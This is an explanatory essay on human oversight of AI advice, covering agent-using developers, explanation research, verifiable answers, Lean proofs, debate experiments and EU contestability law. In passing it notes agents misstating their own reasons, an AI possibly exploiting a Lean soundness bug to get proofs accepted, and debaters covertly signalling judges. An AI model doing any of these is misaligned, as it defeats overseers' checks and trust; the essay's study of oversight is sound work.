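Participants in these experiments make about a dozen decisions in a single session. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who use agents to write and change code, nearly all of them several times a week.

The agents displayed their reasoning as they worked, but most of the developers never made a point of reading it. One looked only at the agent's plan and the end result, and did not care about the steps in between. Another said that an agent describes its own reasons incorrectly around 10% of the time, and that its wording is just as confident when it does.

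When it came to reviewing finished work, the developers relied on shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as a sign that the code was correct, although code can pass its tests and still be broken.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

One developer had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, much as the car buyers did.

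Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line of code that other people's work would depend on. Another, for a large change, had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the code, and used it to check that the main parts were there and properly connected. The diagram is also an explanation, but of the program rather than the agent's reasons for writing it that way. Explaining the program seems more useful to someone looking for mistakes in it.

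The interviews are limited evidence because the developers described their own habits and nobody counted the errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues think skimming is riskier on longer tasks, which produce more reasoning to read.

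An overseer who finds a mistake may still stop bothering to correct it. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether their corrections made any difference, and the course used their feedback to update the assistant only once. A new filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and the tutors liked sharing cases with each other, but they still doubted that their corrections mattered. Better explanations of the assistant's answers would not have fixed this problem, and the researchers concluded that better screens could not fix it either.

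### Task and presentation instead of kind

Haag argues that the kind of explanation matters less than how well its presentation suits the task (known as cognitive fit). When information comes in a form that doesn't suit the problem, people have to translate it before they can use it, which takes effort and makes mistakes more likely. Haag therefore doesn't conclude that explanations are useless.

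Cohen and colleagues' results seem to support this. A student can compare a law-school question with its explanation sentence by sentence, because both are arguments in words, but has to turn the explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. However, the two tasks also used different models, whose explanations may have differed in quality, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered.

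Another of their results is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the reply. A third group of students answered the same law-school questions with explanations written by human experts. Like ChatGPT-5's explanations, these gave written reasons for an answer, yet the students who read them were right only 55.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who read ChatGPT-5's. The task and the kind of explanation were the same and the presentation was at least similar, so the particular text evidently matters a great deal.

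Spillner and colleagues tested presentation more directly, since all their explanations listed how much each fact about a student counted. Compared with no explanation, bar charts multiplied the odds that people would switch to the system's answer by 4.9, and full sentences by 6.5. Coloured highlighting had no clear effect. Some of this difference may be due to the system rather than the format, because the charts and sentences came from a second round with a real model, while the highlighting came from the round without one. The more persuasive formats led people to accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

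In Haag's data, the benefit of explanations varies less between experiments than it should if it depended entirely on how well the explanation fit the task. About half of the variation among the 68 comparisons with unexplained advice was more than chance would produce. Without five extreme results, that share fell to 15%, and the remaining 63 comparisons were consistent with a small benefit of about 0.10 nearly everywhere. Those five may be cases where the fit was unusually good or bad, or they may be flukes. Finding out would require experiments that vary task and presentation separately.

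The reply also gives too little weight to the kind of explanation. The three kinds in the meta-analysis all relate an output to the facts of the case or to similar cases, and none is designed to let a person check the answer. Mishra and colleagues connect their result to Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's thesis that explanations help when they let people verify the advice. The explanations in their experiment showed people how the model had assessed the price, but gave them no new evidence about the car.

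## Proof-like explanations: answers that can be checked

Most explanations in experiments with AI advice describe or defend an answer without helping anyone test it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this is why these explanations rarely improve people's decisions. In their view, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They think that whether it describes what produced the answer matters much less for a single decision.

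They support this with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They classified five of these tasks, including mazes and trivia questions, as ones where explanations allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

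Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, which may explain why their thesis fits those results so closely. They judged that written reasons for a logical-reasoning answer did not allow it. Yet in Cohen and colleagues' later experiment, students who read such reasons for law-school questions did better than the model alone. Perhaps those texts were easier to check. To test the thesis properly, researchers would have to measure how hard each explanation is to check, for instance by timing the check, before looking at whether the explanation helped.

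### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose you want two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. If you try the primes in order, 22 fail before you reach 83. If someone tells you that 8051 = 83 × 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication, and it doesn't matter how they found the numbers.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI system reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. You can trace the line to see whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, you would have to trust the system, ignore it or solve the maze yourself. Computer scientists call an aid like this drawing a certificate. If someone claims that three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, a finished colouring is a certificate. You can check it by going through the connections once, but nobody knows a way of finding such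 colourings that stays fast for every large network.

When answers are easy to check, even a system that is usually wrong can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine one that labels pictures correctly 10% of the time, with explanations that always reveal whether it is right. Avery, who labels 80% of pictures correctly without help, accepts the system's right answers and labels the rest alone, scoring 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who gets 50% without help, reaches only 55%. Both spot every error, but Blake often can't replace the wrong label with the right one.

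Some checks can confirm that a solution exists but can't rule one out. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the maze may still have another path that works. Likewise, multiplying 83 by 87 shows that this pair is wrong, but not that 8051 is prime.

A small change to the question can also leave you unable to check the answer. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI says which one is nearest. A path to that exit shows that you can reach it, but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve the problem. You could then compare the lengths, but you would still have to trust that the AI hadn't missed a shorter path to one of the other exits.

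Highlighting the text that supports an answer can let you check the answer in one task but not in another. If an AI system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the relevant sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, you can check the answer by reading that sentence. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, you have to read the rest of the review to find out that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

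People also have to find the check worth doing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much they overrelied on the AI.

### Decisions without a cheap check

Nobody can immediately confirm a doctor's prediction that a patient will live at least five years. The doctor can check the test results and how often the prediction software has been right about similar patients, but the outcome depends partly on things that have not happened yet. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether someone will commit another crime.

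Fok and Weld also describe two loan applicants with identical files, one of whom later repays while the other defaults. No explanation based on the files could reveal which forecast was wrong. By the usual definition, a loan officer who accepts the same forecast for both overrelies on it in one case but not the other. They therefore prefer to ask whether the officer relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the system or the officer's own judgment, given what the officer could know at the time. That seems fairer to the officer, though it requires a good record of how often the system and the officer are each right.

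Hiring decisions are even harder to check. An employer learns how the person it hired performs, but not how the rejected candidates would have performed. Even with all the facts, two managers may disagree about what makes a good colleague. Fok and Weld draw on psychologists who distinguish problems with a demonstrably correct answer from matters of judgement. Hiring involves both, since a manager can verify that a candidate has a nursing licence but not that she is the best candidate.

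An explanation may still expose a bad reason in such cases, but whoever notices it then has to work out the answer, as with the fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner.

### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

In mathematics, software can check a formal proof, which is an argument written in a language so exact that every step can be tested against fixed rules. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013, is a programming language and a tool for writing and checking these proofs. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) explains that a small trusted program called the kernel checks the finished proof. Nobody therefore has to trust the person, search program or language model that produced it.

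In December 2026, OpenAI released six AI-written papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that if a space matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous stretching, it also matches it smoothly, without creases. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the release includes a Lean proof that a particular space is a counterexample, and Lean's checker accepted the proof. Someone who doubts the result can run the checker again without retracing how the AI found the space.

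One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, and the accepted proof covers only one. But the papers also state that infinitely many such spaces exist, so a reader needs to know which statement Lean checked.

### Whether the checked statement is the intended one

According to Lean's manual, when Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. This is informative only if the formal statement expresses what people meant, the people who wrote the libraries were honest, and the axioms are sound. The difference between the statement a program checked and the claim people care about is often called the specification gap.

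A paper's Lean code can leave out its main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, recommends running some tests on AI-written code before relying on it. Nobody had yet done this systematically for the OpenAI papers. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the post as reporting that, of 290 results with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the conjecture, but readers who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

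The checker can also have faults. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept an invalid proof, and an AI system trying to get its proofs accepted might find and exploit another. Xena treats these worries as a reason to test the code rather than to ignore Lean.

Every proof also depends on shared definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues welcomed AI's new skill at formal proof but warned that a poorly planned rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

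The hypothetical lender could use the same methods to prove that its software applies the formula correctly to every application. Such a proof would rule out errors such as counting the refused applicant's debt twice, but it would not show whether the lender should have the postcode rule.

The lender could instead try to prove that two applicants with the same income and debt always get the same decision. This proof would fail, because the applicant scores 0.1 while her colleague in an unflagged district scores 0.5. Formal methods can therefore expose the postcode rule, but only after someone has decided that postcodes shouldn't matter and written that down as a requirement.

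### Knowing that a result holds and understanding why

A valid proof of exactly the right statement may still leave readers with no idea why the statement is true. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, illustrates this with two proofs that the product of two sums of two squares is always a sum of two squares. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 7² + 4².

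The first proof is a formula:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who knows school algebra can multiply out both sides and confirm that they are equal. This makes the theorem certain, but Avigad thinks it remains mysterious because we can't see where the right-hand side came from.

The second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. So 5 is the norm of 2 + i, and 13 is the norm of 3 + 2i. Multiplying these two numbers gives 4 + 7i, whose norm is 4² + 7² = 65. The product of two sums of squares has to be a sum of squares, because it is a norm. The proof also explains why 65 is also 8² + 1². The number 3 − 2i has the same norm as 3 + 2i, and multiplying it by 2 + i gives 8 − i.

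The philosopher Mark Steiner distinguished proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only establish it. Avigad prefers to describe understanding as a set of abilities. Besides confirming each step, someone who understands a proof can find similar proofs and recognise other problems the method would solve.

Mathematicians have long wanted to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map. Avigad quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the ensuing controversy came from people's wish to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about it.

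AI has made the question more pressing. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked in *The Purpose of Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) whether readers would be satisfied with a Lean-checked proof of P ≠ NP that they couldn't understand. (P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.) Six months later, AI-written results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came out with Lean proofs. Fortnow wrote in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that researchers were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way people could follow.

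Certainty that an answer is correct is enough for an overseer who only has to accept or reject it. Deciding whether to trust the same method on a different problem requires some of the abilities that Avigad describes.

### Proofs about a model

A proof can also be about the AI system itself, which is more useful to an auditor than a proof of one output. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves minimum accuracies for 151 very small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Each network received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest.

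There were few enough possible inputs, 64⁴ or about 17 million, that the researchers could run a network on all of them and count its mistakes. This proves the network's accuracy, but the proof is very long, and the same method would be impossible for a chatbot. The researchers then looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks worked. The networks gave larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copied the number with the most weight.

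Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table compares three of them. Each proof's length is the number of calculations needed to run it.

| What the proof uses | Average accuracy it guarantees | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside of the network | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| How the network divides into parts | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also what the parts do | 70.2% | About 2 million |

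Shorter proofs guaranteed a lower accuracy, but they required and provided more understanding of the network. The parts of the proofs that Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten seemed to correspond to parts of the network they didn't understand. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful description of the network guaranteed a higher accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its accuracy without showing why the result holds, much like the computer proof of the four-colour theorem.

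The main obstacle was noise, the small errors that a simplified description of a network leaves in each part. A proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way unless someone can show that they don't. In practice the combined error was tiny, but the worst case was so large that some of the guarantees were too weak to be useful. These networks also had only one layer and a task with an exact definition of success. An auditor who wanted to prove that a chatbot is honest would first have to define honesty in a form that a program could check.

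### Checking by asking questions

Many answers are too long for one person to check in full. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person could instead accept a language model's claim after questioning the model about parts of it. The paper adapts interactive proofs, an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. It calls the goal "verifiability without transparency", because the person relies only on the checks, without looking inside the model or learning how it reached its answer.

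In the main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's keynote must not overlap with Lee's panel. She then picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it if enough checks pass. She may also ask the model clarifying questions, but she doesn't count the answers as evidence, because only the random checks have a known chance of exposing a conflict no matter how cleverly the model replies.

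That chance can be small. If one requirement out of 20 fails, a random check misses it with probability 19/20, and the organiser needs 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%. She would do better to check all 20 once. Random checks save work when a false claim would fail a large share of them. Freivalds' test, for example, checks whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. A wrong result passes each round with a probability of at most 1/2, so it passes five rounds at most about 3% of the time.

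Classical interactive proofs assume that the verifier never slips. Zhang and colleagues allow for human error. Let q be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − c(1 − q)

For Freivalds' test, q is 0.5. If the person gets each check right 90% of the time, the bound rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and a wrong result could pass five rounds about 5% of the time. A correct result is guaranteed only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing all five, even if the model always answers properly. Adding checks catches more false claims but also gives a tired reviewer more chances to reject a true one.

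Several small checks can be more reliable than one big check if each is much easier. In another example, a person who multiplies the tables directly might accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time, compared with 3.3% for five rounds of Freivalds' test. These figures depend on assumptions about mental effort, and halving the assumed effort of the direct method lowers the 6.2% to 3.4%.

Zhang and colleagues had no human participants, so nobody knows the value of c for a real reviewer. They ran simulations in which a second language model questioned the first. Answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

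### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to oversee systems more capable than the judge. Each debater has a reason to point out flaws that the judge would miss, so the debaters can narrow a long argument to one disputed point that the judge can settle. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

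In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and related procedures on 507 people recruited online. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

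Participants chose which of two statements they thought was true and rated their confidence. In the basic debate condition, they then read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI expert argued for one of the statements and answered the participant's questions.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
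|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from the weighted vote were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). But the debate group started well below chance, so much of its improvement only brought it back to 50%. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 90 members, and with so few people 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The difference between debate and consultancy afterwards could also be due to chance.

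The evidence that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions is weak, although Carro and colleagues conclude that it does. People who read a debate on one question and then answered a related one were right 58.4% of the time (95% interval 49% to 67%), which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). A judge may have learned which side won one argument without revising the false belief behind their first answer.

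Confidence after the debate was a better guide to accuracy. Across the groups that read debates on their own question, 61.3% of judgments were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold, so an organisation that relied on it would have to send most cases to someone else. Discussing the question in a group after the debate did not improve accuracy.

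The arguments in these debates also gave judges little to verify. Someone who doesn't know what American aviation policy was in the 1970s can't confirm it from a 100-word argument, even if the opponent disputes it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied computer programs and logic puzzles, which offer more to check, but they used AI models as judges. One model proposed a solution and another could criticise it.

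Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. For example, a critic might supply an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through it. Such an input is a certificate that the solution is wrong, unlike a broken path through a maze. In these pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

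A debate can also influence its judge in ways the verdict does not reveal. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose among winning arguments to convey information unrelated to the question.

### Helping people question a model

Debate experiments usually give the judge no reason to favour either side, but an overseer often knows which answer the system gave and that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*. In their first experiment, 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. Its direct answer was right for three of the four questions.

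Participants answered alone, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. All received advice on questioning the model, such as asking for specific facts before the overall answer.

Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage. It made people more accurate when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers.

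Some participants did find real errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. But unlike the organiser's random checks, the participants' questions had no known chance of exposing a wrong answer, so a conversation without contradictions was only weak evidence that the model was right.

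In the second experiment, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. Half the people also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but the guidance did not help overall. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, one of the five that Fok and Weld count in favour of their thesis. In that study, people who talked to a model did better than either the model or people alone. But on questions of factual knowledge, participants were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the model. Many may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. People who do this can beat the model without being able to check its answers, but their advantage shrinks as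 models learn what people know.

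## Justificatory explanations and the contesting of decisions

A loan applicant can accept that the lender followed its formula and still object to being refused. She may think that the formula counts something it shouldn't, that the lender has her income wrong, or that it overlooked something important about her. To get the decision reversed, she usually needs to know what produced it and what is supposed to justify it.

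### A cause of a decision and a reason for it

The English word "reason" can mean a cause or a consideration in favour of an action. The reason why a bridge collapsed is a cause, and it does not justify the collapse. A reason to close a bridge counts in favour of closing it, even if the authorities ignore it. Philosophers call the first an explanatory reason and the second a normative reason. The two often coincide when people act, because people often do things for the reasons that favour doing them. But the factors that cause a credit formula to reject an applicant need not be good reasons for rejecting them.

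The hypothetical lender refused an applicant whose postcode was flagged. Without the flag, she would have scored 0.5, just enough for the loan. "We refused you because of your postcode" is a faithful causal explanation, but it does not justify the refusal. To justify it, the lender would have to add that people in flagged districts default more often, that the list is up to date, and that it is fair to count this against someone who had no part in her neighbours' defaults. The applicant can dispute all of these claims, and no analysis of the formula could settle whether the refusal was fair.

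Suppose that she lost her job the week before she applied, and that the formula has no input for employment. Her unemployment is a good reason to refuse the loan, but it had no effect on the decision. If the lender writes "we refused you because you are out of work", it gives her a sound justification but a false account of what happened. She may then find a job at her old salary, reapply and be refused again. Nobody who reads the letter will learn about the postcode list, which will keep affecting other applicants from her district.

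The lender could instead admit that the postcode caused the refusal, and add that it has reviewed the case and would now refuse her because she has no job. That would be a new decision on different grounds, and she could contest it separately.

### Why people might be owed reasons

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people. We ask a judge which considerations supported the sentence, not what happened in the judge's brain, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form. But a judge at least claims to have weighed the considerations in the judgment. The lender's formula did not weigh considerations in that sense, so somebody has to write the reasons for it, and may choose flattering ones. A formula also applies the same rule to thousands of people, which might justify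 a higher standard than we apply to a single official. People also misreport their reasons, though, so human decisions are not an ideal standard either.

Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel and colleagues argued in 2022 that someone who makes the final decision on a system's recommendation can be properly responsible for the result only if they have an explanation of the recommendation, and that explanations that give reasons are especially suitable. This is most plausible when the person and the system disagree. A manager who likes a candidate can weigh "she has never led a team" against her own impression, but can do little with a score of 0.31. However, in the experiments on explained advice, explanations often led people to follow more recommendations without catching more of the wrong ones, so the manager might feel better informed without judging candidates any better.

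According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation on the basis of people's interest in informed self-advocacy, and the ability to contest decisions is central to that interest. One of her cases is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. A lawsuit alleged that an algorithm had used personality tests irrelevant to the low-skilled service jobs he wanted, and had rejected people with certain mental health conditions. Behm could hardly have objected without learning that the test had counted against him.

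Huang and Grote report several objections to Vredenburgh's right to explanation. Some critics think it would demand more transparency than we expect of other institutions, or even of good science. Others doubt that ordinary people know enough about statistics or the relevant field to use an explanation. Still others accept the right but think self-advocacy is not enough to establish it. Some critics would have independent bodies check that systems are safe or study their effects on society. Huang and Grote reply that these alternatives leave no role for the individual. This seems right, because even a well-tested system makes mistakes, and the person affected by a mistake may be the only one with a motive to find it.

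### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a company relies on a contract or on the person's explicit consent to make such a decision, Article 22 gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

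The leading case on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain data about her, and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. Since the actual profiling had led to the refusal, the Vienna court hearing the dispute saw clear signs that this information was contrary to the facts, so the explanation CK received was probably unfaithful.

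The Vienna court had asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her verify this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the surrounding year.

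The Court of Justice of the European Union described the right differently, as one to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The company cannot avoid its duty to explain by pointing out that its system is complicated.

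The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. A justification composed afterwards would not suffice, however good it was. The judgment also links the right to an explanation to contestation, since people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their right to challenge it. It does not require the company to defend its rule as fair when explaining it.

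Under the judgment, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The judgment does not require this kind of counterfactual explanation, nor does it establish that one statement of the form "with a higher income you would have passed" is always enough.

CK may still be unable to check whether the explanation is true. Another part of Article 15 lets her check the data about herself, but the judgment does not give her the formula. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. Austria could not exclude access in every case involving a trade secret. A judge, rather than CK, may therefore compare the explanation with the system.

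The AI Act adds another right in *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can also cover decisions by an official who relies on a score.

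Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect until 2 December 2027, when the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk start to apply, along with Article 14. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the August date as the Act's general start date and makes no exception for Article 86. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same two dates.

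Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that its practical impact may be limited because the GDPR overshadows it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, holds that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This is a stricter test than whether people received an explanation or found it clear.

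### Changing the next decision or reversing the last one

Recourse concerns what a person can change to get a different decision next time, while contestation concerns the decision already made. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by what the person believes. A borrower who wants recourse accepts that she would probably not have repaid the loan and wants to become someone who would, while a borrower who contests the decision thinks she would have repaid it.

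People need different information to contest a decision than to get a better result next time. "You would have got the loan with an income of 60,000 euros" gives a refused applicant a target but no grounds for complaint, unless she already earns that much. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who would have got an interview if she had been three years younger. She can't act on that, but it may be excellent evidence of age discrimination. They conclude that we can't expect one counterfactual explanation to serve both purposes.

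Recourse can even make a decision harder to contest, as the postcode example shows. The lender could truthfully advise the applicant to move to an unflagged district. The advice would work, but by giving it, the lender would treat the list as something she has to adapt to rather than something the lender might have to give up.

Recourse also rests on the assumption that the lender and the applicant want the same thing, since the lender gains a customer if she improves her finances. But when she contests a decision, the lender may prefer that she find nothing wrong with it. The lender can then choose, from many true explanations, one that gives her no grounds for a challenge. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking" and propose that lenders should give the explanation that best conveys why the decision occurred. Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough, because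 an applicant's race might have changed the decision without being the main reason for it.

### Holding a lender to its own standards

A borrower who thinks she would have repaid still has to show that the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues define mistakes by the decision maker's own principles, partly because most disputes never reach a court. If a lender wants to lend only to people who will repay, its decision is normatively correct when it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't. "Normatively" here refers only to the lender's aim, which need not be morally good.

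Since the lender can't see the future, it has to accept some risk. It might approve anyone with more than a 70% probability of repaying. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from this threshold and the person's true probability, given the features that the lender considers. The actual decision can differ because the model misestimates the probability or because the lender has the wrong data. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the three decisions are:

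- normatively correct: d* = y, where y is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not;
- epistemically correct: d = 1 if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability for someone with features x and τ is the threshold;
- actual: d̂ = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file.

If a loan applicant's true probability of repaying is 80%, a refusal based on the model's estimate of 60% is epistemically incorrect. If she would have fallen ill and defaulted, the same refusal was normatively correct, but only by luck.

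Freiesleben and colleagues then rank four claims that a person might establish, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what the person would really do. |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one that the person's features warrant. |
| Somewhere contestability | Someone with similar features would get an unwarranted decision. |
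| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model gives someone with similar features the wrong probability. |

If the data are right, an error at the second level implies an error at the third, and an error at the third implies one at the fourth. The reverse implications do not hold. An error at the first level does not imply one at the second either, since a lender can do everything right and still refuse someone who would have repaid.

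### Why common explanations reveal only nearby errors

People often hope to contest a decision by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this on public German credit data. The model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. It seems obvious that such similar requests should get the same answer and that asking for more should not help. LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case, also gave loan size a positive weight.

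This model is flawed, but the applicant can't conclude that the refusal was wrong, because the approval at 1,382 might be the mistake. The researchers had let the model grow without limits, and it was right 68% of the time. Since 70% of the people in the data were good credit risks, approving everyone would have done slightly better.

In a simplified version of their mathematical examples, each applicant has a single score from 0 to 1 that equals the applicant's true probability of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone above 0.5. The model estimates this probability as 2 × score for scores up to 0.5 and as 2 − 2 × score for higher scores, so its estimate rises and then falls.

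| Score | True probability | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Warranted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.55 | 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |

The applicant with a score of 0.20 learns that a tiny increase would have got them the loan. This reveals a real error at 0.26, but the decision to refuse this applicant was correct. For the applicant with 0.60, LIME would show that a higher score lowers the estimate, which is absurd and reveals that the model's probabilities are wrong. Yet the model makes the right decision for this applicant and for everyone with a score within 0.1 of theirs.

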